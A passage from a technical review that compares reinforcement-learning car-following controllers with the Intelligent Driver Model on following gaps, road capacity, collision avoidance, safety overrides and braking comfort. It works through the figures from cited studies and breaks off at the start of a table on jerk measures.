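The IDM's 3.9 s gap is nearly twice the usual advice for a dry road and about right for a wet one. National Highways' *Tailgating and how to avoid it* recommends at least two seconds on English roads, and at least double that in the wet. With SWOV's figures for a wet road, a one-second reaction and braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 96 m to stop from 95 km/h. The IDM's gap of 103 m is the only one in the table long enough for the follower to stop in time if the leader stopped instantly.

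But the IDM's extra gap is largest when traffic flows freely near the desired speed and almost disappears in a jam, where it is needed more. SWOV reports that rear-end collisions are much more frequent in rush hours than at other times. An engineer who wants a larger safety margin would do better to raise the desired time gap T, which adds room at every speed, and use a version of the model that keeps to that gap.

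Some learned drivers have the opposite problem and follow too closely, which Dutch police blame for 80% of rear-end collisions, according to SWOV. If Zhu and colleagues' 1.26 s target includes the length of a 5 m car in front, the actual time gap is less than one second at speeds below 69 km/h. Below 50 km/h, it is less than 0.9 s, the threshold for German fines. A computer may react faster than a person, which would justify a gap shorter than two seconds. But most of these simulations let the car respond instantly, so they can't show how much of the gap a real car's sensors and brakes would need.

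A road can carry more traffic when drivers keep shorter gaps. If every driver on a Dutch motorway kept a headway of two seconds, each lane would carry 3,600 / 2 = 1,800 vehicles an hour. According to SWOV, the actual capacity is 2,000 to 2,500, because drivers follow more closely than the advised two seconds. Zhu and colleagues said they included headway in their reward because short headways increase road capacity.

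*Macroscopic Characteristics* measured the trade-off with lines of 100 simulated cars. When 60% of its learned drivers had a T of 1.0 s and the rest were split between 1.5 and 2.0 s, capacity was 1,773 vehicles an hour. When 60% had a T of 2.0 s, capacity was 15% lower, at 1,508.

The paper also compared the two kinds of driver at the same T of 1.5 s. Capacity was 1,596 vehicles an hour with only IDM cars and 1,716 with only learned drivers, which is 7.5% more. With three-quarters of the cars learned, capacity was just 2.3% higher, so most of the gain came from replacing the last quarter. The paper attributes the gain to smoother driving. Whatever the cause, its densities show that the extra capacity came from closer spacing. Both kinds of traffic reached their peak flow at about 35 km/h, where the learned cars had 20 m from one front bumper to the next and the IDM cars had 22 m. At that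 speed the IDM's equilibrium gap barely exceeds its target, so the formula's shape explains little of the difference. All the runs began with a single simulated leader, so a gain of a few per cent may not hold behind other leaders.

The road capacity lost to a 103 m gap matters only when the road is nearly full, and in dense traffic other drivers may move into the gap. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 25,906 highway scenarios recorded by Waymo's automated cars. Drivers cut in ahead of the Waymo car with a median gap of 7.6 m, compared with 9.6 m ahead of a human driver, and the difference remained when the researchers matched the speeds. They suggest that people have learned to expect cautious driving from automated cars. Their figures do not measure whether a long following gap attracts more cut-ins.

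If longer gaps invite cut-ins, a defensive gap could partly defeat its purpose, since each cut-in replaces a long gap with a short one. The IDM is also slow to restore its gaps. In the *SEIDM* tests, after cars joined a settled line at random points, traffic took 34 minutes to settle again with the ordinary IDM and 21 minutes with the modified version.

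## Avoiding collisions

In the most direct comparison, the IDM and a learned driver with the same target time gap avoided collisions almost equally well, although the IDM's longer actual gap should give it more room to brake. Learned drivers differ far more from each other, depending on how hard they can brake and whether their training included emergencies.

### Fifteen leaders from Naples

Hart and colleagues simulated a follower behind each of 15 leaders recorded in Naples, once with their learned driver and once with the IDM. Both used the default values from the worked example. The team calculated the time-to-collision (TTC) at every time step.

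Neither driver hit the vehicle ahead. The lowest time to collision (TTC) was 1.99 s for the learned driver and 2.04 s for the IDM. Apart from some values around 2 s, the learned driver's TTCs were higher than the IDM's.

The two minimums differ by only 0.05 s, which is 25 cm of road at a closing speed of 5 m/s. Each minimum comes from a single moment, and the learned driver's comes from a single trained network. Li and Okhrin's driver, trained with the same reward, got as low as 0.48 s. Retraining could easily change the result by more than 0.05 s.

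The learned driver's lowest value occurred when the vehicle ahead braked to a standstill at about 6 m/s². Hart and colleagues attribute the IDM's slightly better minimum to its larger following gap, which they see as "a more defensive driving style".

### Is the IDM more defensive?

The IDM's larger gap can explain its higher minimum TTC. When both cars are travelling at 12 m/s, the IDM follower settles at a gap of 26 m, although its target is 20 m. If the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² to a stop, the follower's TTC falls to about 2.2 s, calculated in steps of 0.1 s. With IDM+, the variant that settles at exactly 20 m, TTC falls to about 1.9 s under the same braking.

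The extra 6 m therefore amounts to about a quarter of a second, five times the difference that Hart and colleagues found. The IDM's extra gap shrinks at lower speeds, and so does this advantage. But the calculation suggests that the IDM's slightly better minimum came from the shape of its formula near the desired speed, and that a learned driver with an equal gap might have matched or beaten that minimum.

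The gap can't explain the rest of the results. A driver with a smaller gap can have a higher time to collision (TTC) only if it closes in on the car ahead more slowly, so the learned driver must often have done this.

A likely reason is that the two drivers treat the "comfortable deceleration" of 2 m/s² differently. As the IDM approaches an obstacle, its required deceleration moves towards 2 m/s², whereas the learned driver's penalty starts at 1 m/s² if the code matches the printed formula. TTC equals the closing speed divided by twice the required deceleration, so at a closing speed of 8 m/s, a required deceleration of 2 m/s² corresponds to a TTC of 2 s, and 1 m/s² to 4 s. The learned driver therefore had an incentive to slow down earlier.

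The two drivers' parameters were not quite matched, and each of the two mismatches helps a different driver. The IDM formula makes its follower keep extra distance, while the reward makes the learned driver more cautious when closing in. The test shows that both can handle these 15 leaders, but their results are too close to rank them.

The IDM does not always keep the larger gap either. When Li and Okhrin ran both kinds of driver behind a Naples leader, the reward-trained driver kept the larger gap at high speed. At low speed and at standstill, the IDM was so close to the leader that they call it a potential safety risk. A different choice of IDM parameters could produce this reversal, since a stationary IDM car's distance from the leader depends only on the minimum-gap setting.

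### A leader that brakes at full force

None of the lead vehicles from Naples was an especially hard test for a driver that can brake at 9 m/s², so Hart and colleagues also created an artificial speed profile for the leader that included two dangerous situations.

In the first scenario, the leader was stationary and the follower started 200 m behind it. The learned driver accelerated to 15 m/s, began to slow when the gap fell below 70 m, and stopped about 2 m behind the leader. Its braking peaked at about 2 m/s², the comfortable value. The IDM would have started braking earlier, because at 15 m/s with a 70 m gap its formula already gives a deceleration of 2.7 m/s².

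In the second scenario, the leader drives off, settles below 15 m/s and then brakes at 9 m/s² to a full stop. The follower is close to its target gap when the leader starts braking. It stops without a collision, and its braking peaks at about 5 m/s².

That is more than the situation required. If both cars had been travelling at 12 m/s, for example, the leader would have needed 8 m to stop, and the follower could have taken 26 m to stop and still kept its minimum gap of 2 m. Constant braking at 2.8 m/s² from the start would have been enough. The learned driver probably needed to brake harder than that because it built up its braking gradually, which a passenger would also prefer.

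Hart and colleagues did not run the IDM in this test. In a calculation of the same emergency at 12 m/s, an IDM follower with the default values also stops safely, braking at a peak of about 4.7 m/s² from its larger starting gap. There is therefore no obvious difference in how well the two models avoid a collision when the leader brakes fully, as long as both have adequate brakes and react without delay.

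### What a 3 m/s² limit costs

Many learned drivers do not have proper brakes. The one that Zhu and colleagues trained, for example, can't brake harder than 3 m/s².

If both cars start at speed v and the follower brakes less hard than the leader, the gap keeps shrinking until the follower stops. To avoid a collision, it must start with a gap of at least

v² / (2 × follower's braking) − v² / (2 × leader's braking)

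At 15 m/s, a follower braking at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 m to stop, and a leader braking at 9 m/s² needs 12.5 m. To avoid a collision, the follower must start at least 25 m behind, even if it reacts instantly. A one-second reaction delay would raise this to 40 m.

In *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Ma and Lai (2024) retrained Zhu and colleagues' driver and measured a time gap of 1.24 s, which is only 18.6 m at 15 m/s. The table shows what would happen at several speeds if the leader braked at 9 m/s² and the follower immediately braked at 3 m/s².

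| Speed of both cars | Gap needed | Gap at 1.24 s | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 11.1 m | 12.4 m | no collision |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 25.0 m | 18.6 m | 22 km/h |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 44.4 m | 24.8 m | 39 km/h |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 100 m | 37.2 m | 70 km/h |

The following distance needed to avoid a collision grows with the square of the speed, while the distance provided by a constant time gap grows only in proportion to speed. A time gap of 1.24 s is enough up to about 40 km/h, which covers much of the I-80 jam but not normal motorway speeds. At 15 m/s, a follower with this gap could cope with a leader braking at just under 6 m/s², about as hard as the hardest-braking Naples leader that Hart and colleagues describe.

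Training cannot fix this, because even the best policy can brake at only 3 m/s². The policy could keep a longer gap, but it is rewarded for staying near 1.26 s. Even Hart and colleagues' target gap of 24.5 m at 15 m/s would be half a metre too short with this braking limit.

The same braking limit would also endanger an IDM car. With the parameters from 2000, it would follow at about 85 m at 108 km/h, but it would need 100 m to avoid a collision. If the IDM can brake at 8 or 9 m/s² and the learned driver only at 3 m/s², a comparison between them therefore mostly reflects the difference in braking limits.

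### Zero crashes in recorded traffic

In ordinary traffic, the limit seldom matters. Neither the IDM nor the DDPG driver collided in the approximately 12,100 test events in *FollowNet*. By contrast, a simple network that Chen and colleagues trained to imitate recorded drivers hit the vehicle ahead in 75 of the 1,881 events from the highD motorways.

The absence of crashes in 12,100 independent events is good evidence that both models handle everyday following, but the true rate could still be as high as about one crash in 4,000 events. The events are also limited to ones that human drivers completed safely, so a model that does roughly what the human did will not crash either.

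The benchmark's TTC figures don't show whether the IDM or the DDPG driver is safer. The IDM has the higher "minimum TTC" on four of the six sets of recordings, and the DDPG driver has the higher one on the other two. The values reach 877 s for the IDM and 1,107 s for the DDPG driver. Values this high can't be the lowest TTCs in thousands of events, so they are probably averages of each event's minimum. Such an average depends mostly on events in which the gap barely closed, and those events were never dangerous.

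Tests on recorded traffic can at least reveal a weak model. Hou and colleagues simulated 60 stretches of congested driving in Michigan with five classical models. The IDM, its adaptive-cruise version and the Gipps model had no collisions. The optimal velocity model and an extension of it, the full velocity difference model, hit the car ahead in two of the 60. Both adjust speed towards a target that depends on the gap, and Hou and colleagues suspect that they crashed because neither enforces a minimum distance.

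### How to make the IDM crash

Whether the IDM avoids collisions also depends on its parameters. Laughter placed an IDM follower behind a leader in a simple driving simulator, copied the scene at a chosen moment and made the leader brake in the copy. With the simulator's default parameters, the follower never hit the leader because it kept a large gap.

Laughter then varied the parameters from timid to aggressive, so that the followers also kept the short gaps seen in real traffic. The follower hit the leader in 30.2% of 4,200 braking tests drawn from 700 scenarios. When the leader braked at 6 m/s² and the gap was between 12 and 20 m, the collision rate rose from 22% to 60% as the follower's initial acceleration increased.

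The proof that the IDM is accident-free assumes unlimited braking, so this result doesn't contradict it. According to Laughter, the simulated followers braked more gently than 6 m/s². The 30.2% is not an estimate of real crash risk, because the mix of parameters was not fitted to real drivers and the leader braked in every test. But it shows that a report of no collisions with the IDM means little without the parameters.

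Laughter did not test a learned driver. The same method would work well for one, because copying a scene puts both kinds of driver in the same dangerous state, whatever gap each would normally keep.

### Learning without emergencies

A learned driver's output is reliable only in states similar to those its network trained on, and recorded traffic contains few emergencies. The IDM doesn't have this problem because its formula gives a braking value for any state, however unusual.

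*Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning* (Hart, Okhrin and Treiber, 2024) reports that reinforcement-learning drivers trained on recorded traffic could collide in emergencies, whereas one trained behind randomly generated lead vehicles had no accidents, even when the lead vehicle braked at full force. The tests covered several versions of the reward and used both artificial and real lead vehicles, none of which were in the training data.

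The way DDPG learns makes the shortage of emergencies worse. An emergency lasting 3 s produces 30 time steps. In the replay buffer of 20,000 steps that Zhu and colleagues used, those steps would make up, on average, 1.5 of the 1,024 examples in each training batch. After 33 minutes of simulated driving, newer steps would have replaced them. Nearly all the training would be on ordinary following, and the network could lose whatever it had learned about the emergency.

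Hart found the same weakness in a different task, obstacle avoidance, and calls it the "curse of rarity". According to the 2025 thesis, using a simulator doesn't solve the problem by itself, because training environments that imitate natural conditions also contain too few critical situations. The designer must deliberately add more. Hart also proposes changing what the driver observes and what the reward measures, for example by including time-to-collision (TTC).

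The reward of Zhu and colleagues already includes TTC, but the balance between terms also matters. This reward could encourage the aggressive approaches that the 2024 study warns of. Reaching the ideal headway one second sooner can add as much as 6.6 points. A TTC of 3 s subtracts 0.29 points per time step, so the maximum gain offsets 2.3 s of driving at that TTC. A driver far behind its leader can therefore get a higher reward by rushing up to it and braking late.

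The argument for training with artificial leaders is convincing, but the extra emergencies help only if a driver crashes in a full-braking test because it never learned to brake hard. They don't help if its action limits prevent hard braking. To isolate the effect of the training data, an experiment has to give every driver the same braking limit.

The 2024 study also compared its driver with classical car-following models and reports equal or better results. The IDM had no crashes behind the Naples leaders, so any other driver could at best match it on collisions there. The main safety gain from random leaders is over other learned drivers.

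### From a Californian jam to German motorways

Liu and colleagues measured how well a driver trained in one kind of traffic copes with another. They trained Zhu and colleagues' driver five times on 70% of the I-80 recordings, and did the same with a version that had a new safety term. Neither version had a collision on the remaining I-80 recordings.

They then varied the leaders' speeds at random over a wider range. When the range was extended by 50%, so that leaders reached 135 km/h, all five original drivers crashed at least once in the worst case, averaging 2.4 collisions each, while the drivers with the new term had none. When it was extended by 90%, so that leaders reached 171 km/h, the two groups performed almost the same. In the worst case, the original drivers averaged 47.2 collisions in about 400 test episodes, and those with the new term averaged 46.0.

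The more realistic test used 1,881 events from highD. *FollowNet*, which Liu and colleagues cite, has the same number of highD test events, so the two studies probably used the same ones. If so, their results are directly comparable.

| Driver | Fitted or trained on | Average collisions in 1,881 events |
|---|---|---|
| IDM (Chen and colleagues) | highD | 0 |
| DDPG, rewarded for matching human gaps (Chen and colleagues) | highD | 0 |
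| DDPG, Zhu and colleagues' reward (Liu and colleagues) | I-80 | 15 |
| The same with the new safety term (Liu and colleagues) | I-80 | 8.5 |
| The same with the new safety term and a jerk limit (Liu and colleagues) | I-80 | 43.25 |

Fifteen collisions in 1,881 events is a rate of 0.8%. Each event lasts 15 s, so this is about one crash per half hour of ordinary motorway driving. A learned driver that has no collisions in one dataset can evidently be dangerous in another.

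The table does not compare the IDM fairly with the I-80 drivers, because Chen and colleagues fitted their IDM to highD. A fairer test would fit the IDM to I-80 too, then run it on the German motorways. The IDM would probably cope better than the networks, since its desired gap grows with speed by design, but Liu and colleagues did not include an IDM baseline.

Their new safety term is also less cautious than it appears. They introduced it because TTC overlooks cars that follow closely at equal speeds. The term compares the time gap with a threshold:

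threshold = gap / (√(2 × 3 × gap) + leader's speed)

A time gap below this threshold means that the required deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², the car's maximum. The penalty begins only when the follower can no longer avoid a collision unless the leader speeds up. The example state requires a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², so it incurs no penalty. Following 5 m behind a leader at 15 m/s also incurs no penalty, although the term was meant to penalize this case.

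It is therefore hard to see why the new term should halve the collisions, and chance may have played a part. With at most five drivers per average, a single bad training run could account for much of the difference between 15 and 8.5. At least one driver also seems to be missing from the rows with averages of 8.5 and 43.25, because five drivers would need totals of 42.5 and 216.25 collisions to produce them.

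The jerk limit had a larger effect, and in the wrong direction. Adding it multiplied the collisions by five, which the paper describes as a slight increase. Liu and colleagues suggest that the limit slows the car's response in emergencies. Their formula supports this explanation. It sets the threshold for braking at

(follower's speed² − leader's speed²) / (2 × gap)

If this threshold acts as a cap on braking, it is zero whenever the two cars travel at the same speed, however short the gap, so the follower could not begin to brake until the leader was slower. The same combination had no collisions and a smoother ride on the I-80 recordings, so the danger appeared only when the dataset changed.

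### Cut-ins and imperfect sensors

In all these comparisons, the follower has the same leader throughout. Chen and colleagues selected only such events for *FollowNet*. Real drivers must also handle cars that cut in, which can instantly create a dangerous situation.

Suppose a car travelling at 5 m/s moves in 10 m ahead of a follower travelling at 15 m/s. The follower must brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. If it is limited to 3 m/s², it hits the car at a closing speed of more than 6 m/s, whatever its policy. The IDM brakes at its maximum deceleration and avoids the collision. Hart and colleagues' driver can brake hard enough, but its training episodes began with a 120 m gap and a single leader. Once it had learned to keep its distance, it would rarely have met a much slower car 10 m ahead. It may well respond correctly, but we can't tell from its results behind the Naples leaders.

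The simulated followers also receive the exact gap and speeds. The effect of a sensor error is easy to calculate for the IDM. If a follower in equilibrium at 12 m/s measured the leader's speed as 1 m/s too high, it would accelerate at about 0.3 m/s², a mild error that it would soon correct as the gap shrank. For a neural network, the effect depends on the weights and could vary greatly between states, so measuring it requires tests across many states, including the rare ones in which a wrong output causes a crash.

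## Safety rules added to a learned driver

A penalty for dangerous driving makes a learned driver less likely to crash but can't rule out a crash. Many teams therefore add a safety override, a fixed rule that replaces or limits the network's acceleration when the car is in danger. Several learned drivers with such a rule have had no collisions in simulation. How well the rule protects the car depends on the assumptions built into it about brakes, reaction times and other cars.

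### Why a penalty is not enough

Training maximises a total score, so a driver that crashes can still outscore one that does not. If a collision loses 100 points and following very closely gains an extra 0.1 points per time step, then without discounting, a driver that tailgates and crashes once every 2,000 steps (200 s) gains 200 points between crashes and loses only 100. A larger penalty makes tailgating less rewarding but does not rule it out. Discounting reduces the penalty's effect because the crash may be many time steps ahead.

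Training can also fail to find the best driver for a given reward. When Li and Okhrin added human experience to their driver's training but kept the same reward, its lowest time-to-collision (TTC) behind a Naples leader rose from 0.48 s to 3.37 s, compared with 1.98 s for the IDM.

Some algorithms set a limit on dangerous behaviour and automatically raise the penalty while the driver exceeds it. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, point out that violations can still occur, especially early in training or in unfamiliar traffic. In their simulations, such a driver completed 96.9% of two-lane episodes without a collision, but only 40% of those in which it had to take an exit.

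Papers sometimes call a penalty in the reward a constraint. *A Data-Driven Control Framework Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Huang, Lee and colleagues, describes safety constraints built into the driver, but the constraints on speed are reward terms, such as a penalty when the time to collision falls below 2 s. The reward also favours a headway of 1.5 s, but the simulated car settled at about 0.9 s.

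### Braking when the gap is too short

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their driver could still cause collisions after training, despite its TTC penalty. At every time step, their program therefore compares the gap with a safe distance:

safe distance = v × 1 s + v²/(2 × 3) − v_L²/(2 × 3)

Here v is the follower's speed and v_L the leader's, in m/s. The first term is the distance the follower covers during a one-second reaction time. The second is its braking distance at 3 m/s², and the third is the leader's braking distance at the same rate. If the gap is shorter than the safe distance, the car brakes at 3 m/s². Otherwise, it uses the network's acceleration. In the example state (15 m/s, 20 m behind a leader at 5 m/s), the safe distance is 15 + 37.5 − 4.2 = 48.3 m, so the car brakes at 3 m/s².

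With this rule, the driver had no collisions in training or testing. Without it, there were 447 collisions in 3,000 training episodes, or about one for every seven episodes. That count includes early episodes with a nearly random network, and the program added exploration noise throughout, so it is not the crash rate of the finished driver. Zhu and colleagues give no collision count for the finished driver without the rule. In the abstract of their 2019 draft, they mention no override and report that 8% of minimum times to collision were below 5 s, compared with 35% for human drivers. The driver's caution probably came partly from the network.

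The formula assumes that the leader brakes no harder than 3 m/s², which is also the follower's limit. When both cars travel at the same speed, their braking distances cancel, and the safe distance is how far the follower travels during its one-second reaction time, or 15 m at 15 m/s. If the leader can brake at 9 m/s², the follower needs 40 m at that speed.

The simulated car reacts instantly, so it can brake during the reserved second. From a 15 m gap at 15 m/s, it could avoid hitting a leader that braked at up to 5 m/s², but from a 30 m gap at 30 m/s, that limit falls to 3.75 m/s². The I-80 test was unlikely to expose this weakness because Zhu and colleagues took their 3 m/s² limit from the accelerations recorded in that same traffic.

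Correcting the assumption without improving the brakes would nearly halve road capacity. At 15 m/s, with 5 m cars, a lane carries about 2,290 vehicles an hour at the driver's average time gap of 1.24 s, but would carry 1,200 with 40 m gaps. If the follower could also brake at 9 m/s², the original 15 m gap would be enough.

The driver's normal gap of 1.24 s is only about a quarter of a second above the override's one-second threshold. By calculation, the override takes over at this gap as soon as the leader is about 0.7 m/s slower than the car, at almost any speed. It may therefore do much of the braking even in ordinary traffic, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how often it acted.

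This threshold also helps to settle whether the 1.24 s headway includes the length of the leading vehicle. If it included a 5 m vehicle, the gap at 10 m/s would be 7.4 m, well below the 10 m at which the rule brakes. The figure is therefore almost certainly a time gap, which excludes that length.

Each intervention can be uncomfortable. A change from zero acceleration to −3 m/s² in one time step produces a jerk of 30 m/s³, 15 times the comfort limit in Hart and colleagues' reward function.

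### Limiting acceleration at every step

*Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Reinforcement-Learning-Based Car-Following for AVs* (2024) presents SECRM, a driver whose acceleration is limited so that it can still stop if the leader brakes suddenly. The paper criticises time-to-collision thresholds because they ignore a car that follows closely at the same speed as its leader. The choice of threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues fixed it at 4 s, while *SAINT-ACC* (2021) varied it and found a trade-off between safety and traffic efficiency.

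In the SECRM experiments, an earlier learned controller with a time-to-collision (TTC) threshold crashed in both training and testing, while SECRM stayed safe in ordinary driving and emergency braking. SECRM also compared favourably with the IDM, the Gipps model and the Shladover adaptive cruise control model in efficiency, comfort and speed-following.

Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024), in *SECRM-2D*, extend the driver to lane changes and set out the rule in full. The gap must be at least

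r × (v + v′)/2 + v′²/(2d) − v_L²/(2d_L) + s₀

where v′ is the follower's speed at the next time step, r its reaction time, and d and d_L the hardest braking of the follower and the leader. The last term, s₀, is the gap that must remain after both cars have stopped, typically 2 m. The program then works in three steps:

1. It finds the highest v′ for which the actual gap is long enough. This is the highest safe speed.
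2. It subtracts the present speed and divides by r, which gives the highest permitted acceleration.
3. It converts the network's output, a number from −3 to 3, into an acceleration between full braking and that limit.

Even an untrained network can't exceed the limit, because every possible output maps to a permitted acceleration. But the car must start from a safe state. In the example state, with r = 0.1 s, the highest safe speed is 17.9 m/s if both cars can brake at 9 m/s², so the follower may continue at 15 m/s. If both can brake at only 3 m/s², the highest safe speed falls to 11.2 m/s. The follower would then have to slow by 3.8 m/s in 0.1 s, which is impossible at that braking rate.

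### Why SECRM can turn into Gipps

In a single lane, SECRM-2D's reward has two parts:

reward = −|target speed − v| / target speed − w × [change in acceleration / (a + d)]²

The target speed is the highest safe speed or the speed limit, whichever is lower, and a is the maximum acceleration. The second part penalises jrk, with a comfort weight w. If w is zero, the best policy is always to drive at the target speed. Behind a slower leader, this is Gipps' rule, which is to drive at the highest speed from which the car can still stop. Shi and colleagues report that SECRM converges to Gipps in this case. In car-following, the network therefore helps the car stay near Gipps' safe speed more smoothly.

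That speed allows very short gaps. If both cars brake equally well, the equilibrium gap is r × speed + s₀, where r is the reaction time. At 15 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 s, the gap is only 3.5 m, so SECRM would permit the same 5 m tailgating that TTC fails to detect. With a one-second reaction time, the gap would be 17 m.

Small errors in the assumed braking can also cause a crash. At 25 m/s, the equilibrium gap is 4.5 m. If the leader brakes at 9 m/s² and the follower manages only 8 m/s², the follower needs an extra 4.3 m to stop, on top of the distance it covers before it starts braking, and hits the leader. Shi and colleagues' claim of no crashes assumes that braking and reaction times are estimated accurately.

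### SECRM-2D against the IDM with lane changing

Shi and colleagues paired the IDM with MOBIL, a rule for changing lanes when the benefit outweighs the braking the change causes. They tested both drivers on a loop and on a model of a motorway junction near Toronto.

| Test | IDM speed | IDM jerk | IDM crashes | SECRM-2D speed | SECRM-2D jerk | SECRM-2D crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, normal traffic | 27.48 m/s | 0.87 m/s³ | 0% | 32.45 m/s | 0.86 m/s³ | 0% |
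| Loop, heavy traffic | 25.63 m/s | 0.04 m/s³ | 0% | 26.32 m/s | 0.02 m/s³ | 0% |
| Loop, sudden braking | 26.76 m/s | 0.99 m/s³ | 0% | 31.73 m/s | 0.89 m/s³ | 0% |
| Motorway, dense overtaking | 18.67 m/s | 1.23 m/s³ | 13% | 20.38 m/s | 1.08 m/s³ | 0% |
| Motorway, sudden braking | not given | 0.95 m/s³ | 6% | not given | 0.94 m/s³ | 0% |

SECRM-2D was 18% faster in normal traffic on the loop. Most of that difference probably came from overtaking, because the other cars were limited to 17 m/s and the test car to 34 m/s. In heavy traffic, where overtaking was harder, the difference was under 3%. A learned driver without hard limits crashed in 3% of the loop tests in normal traffic, 7% of those in heavy traffic and 21% of those with sudden braking.

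The motorway crash rates are weak evidence about the IDM as a car-following model. The Gipps driver crashed in 14% of the dense overtaking tests and 12% of the sudden-braking tests, although Shi and colleagues describe it as using the same safe speed as SECRM-2D. Something other than the safe-speed rule must have caused those crashes, perhaps the lane-changing rules or different settings. In the sudden-braking test, the lead cars braked at only 3 m/s², which an IDM car with sensible parameters and good brakes should handle easily. A further test, of merging, is best ignored because its IDM and Gipps figures are identical to those for dense overtaking.

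A more realistic reaction time reduces SECRM-2D's speed advantage over the IDM. When Shi and colleagues raised the reaction time of all cars from 0.1 to 1 s, SECRM-2D's average speed while overtaking in dense traffic fell from 21.29 to 19.21 m/s. At 1 s, it was 3% faster than the IDM.

### Barrier-function filters

A control barrier function gives the car a safety margin and limits how fast that margin may shrink. Suppose the margin is the gap minus one second of travel, and it may shrink by at most half its current value per second. The follower must then obey

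acceleration ≤ 0.5 × margin − closing speed

with the margin in metres and the speeds in m/s. At each step, the filter chooses the permitted acceleration closest to the network's output. For a follower travelling at 12 m/s and closing at 1 m/s, the limit is +3 m/s² at a gap of 20 m, zero at 14 m and −0.5 m/s² at 13 m. Braking therefore builds up gradually, which should be more comfortable than a sudden switch to full braking.

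In the example state, the same formula gives a required braking of 7.5 m/s². A car limited to 3 m/s² can't brake that hard, so a filter also has to keep the car out of states where no permitted action remains. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested this by running unsafe learned policies with several filters. Only the filters with a backup control avoided all collisions, both on the policies' own maps and on an unfamiliar one.

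### Combining a learned driver with a classical model

A residual policy adds a learned correction to a classical controller. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the common form:

acceleration = classical acceleration + ω × learned correction

The weight ω sets how much influence the network has. In *Online Adaptive Platoon Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), the classical part supplies about 90% of the control effect. *Multi-residual Mixture of Experts Learning for Cooperative Control in Multi-vehicle Systems* (2025) compares residual drivers with the IDM on emissions, not safety.

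A residual policy is safe only if its correction can't cancel the classical controller's braking. Suppose a designer adds a correction of at most 1 m/s² to the IDM with the worked example's values. At 12 m/s, the largest forward correction would shorten the equilibrium gap from 26 m to 19 m. At very short gaps, the correction could not cancel the IDM's braking if the brakes can produce the deceleration the formula gives.

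The IDM can also take over when the learned driver is about to do something dangerous. Yan and colleagues compared this approach with a safe-distance check that rejects unsafe actions. Their own method uses such a check with up to 11 networks, and if the check rejects one network's choice, another network chooses from the remaining actions. The table shows the share of test episodes without a collision.

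| Driver | Two lanes | Merging | Exiting | Two lanes, forced cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no safety rule | 8.6% | 97.3% | 62.1% | 5.0% |
| Learned, IDM takes over | 89.1% | 48.2% | 97.8% | 78.1% |
| Learned, safe-distance check | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 38.0% |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |

The IDM takeover helped greatly on two lanes but halved the collision-free rate when merging, probably because the IDM responds only to the car ahead, while a merging car also has to fit in front of another car. The unassisted learned driver is a weak baseline because it collided in more than nine out of ten two-lane episodes at speeds below 36 km/h. Yan and colleagues did not test the IDM alone.

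Even the paper's own method crashed in 7.1% of the episodes with forced cut-ins. A safe-distance rule can't guarantee safety when another driver moves in closer than the safe distance. Another weakness is that the method only lets the car hold its speed when the cars ahead and behind are both too close and no lane change is safe.

A classical model can also inform a learned driver without controlling the car. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use the IDM to predict where the vehicles ahead will be, then refine that prediction with a neural network. They use MOBIL for advice on lane changes. The learned driver receives the prediction and the advice alongside its ordinary observations, but does not have to follow either. In simulation, this hybrid outperformed conventional methods in safety,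 efficiency and comfort, but its design does not guarantee that it will avoid a collision.

Hybrids can also help when a collision is hard to avoid. In the emergencies simulated for *How to Brake?* (2025), a classical braking method crashed in 85.3% of cases, a learned driver in 74.7% and a hybrid of the two in 59.9%. The paper does not compare them with the IDM.

### Which part keeps the car safe

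When a learned driver has a hard limit or a filter, most of the protection comes from that rule. SECRM-2D avoided crashes even in early training, when its network accelerated and braked almost blindly. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which tested road boundaries rather than leaders, a deliberately undertrained policy averaged between 7 and 29 collisions in each of four scenarios, and the filter prevented all of them. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) filters a controller that aims for a set speed and ignores the leader.

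A collision-free result for a learned driver with a safety filter is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is safer than the IDM. A fairer comparison would put the same filter on both, or test both without one. Testing without the filter would also show whether the network can recover from dangerous gaps, since training that always includes the filter exposes it to few of them.

But rules can miss dangers that a network can learn to handle. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) placed a car between two others that braked at various rates up to 7.5 m/s². A learned controller avoided a collision in 99% of cases, compared with 36.8% for a conventional combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. In this situation, braking as hard as possible for the car ahead can cause a collision with the car behind. Zhu and colleagues'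 override would brake this way because its formula does not account for the car behind.

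## Braking comfort, for one car and for the cars behind

Passengers notice how hard a car brakes, how suddenly the braking starts and how often it changes. In simulation, reinforcement-learning drivers have usually braked more smoothly than recorded human drivers, but their results against the IDM are mixed. Braking also affects the cars behind, because each follower can amplify or reduce the disturbance from the car ahead.

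### What mean jerk measures

Passengers can brace against steady braking more easily than against a sudden change. De Winkel and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between jerk and how people rate a ride, according to *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*. Researchers agree less on how much jerk is too much. Hart and colleagues put the comfort limit at 1.5 or 2 m/s³, while *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) penalises jerk only above 4 m/s³.

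Most studies report mean jerk, the average absolute jerk over a drive. It equals the sum of the sizes of the changes in acceleration divided by the driving time, so it doesn't depend on how suddenly each change happens. The table shows three invented drives of 100 s each, with a time step of 0.1 s.

| Drive | Mean jerk | Highest jerk | Mean squared jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
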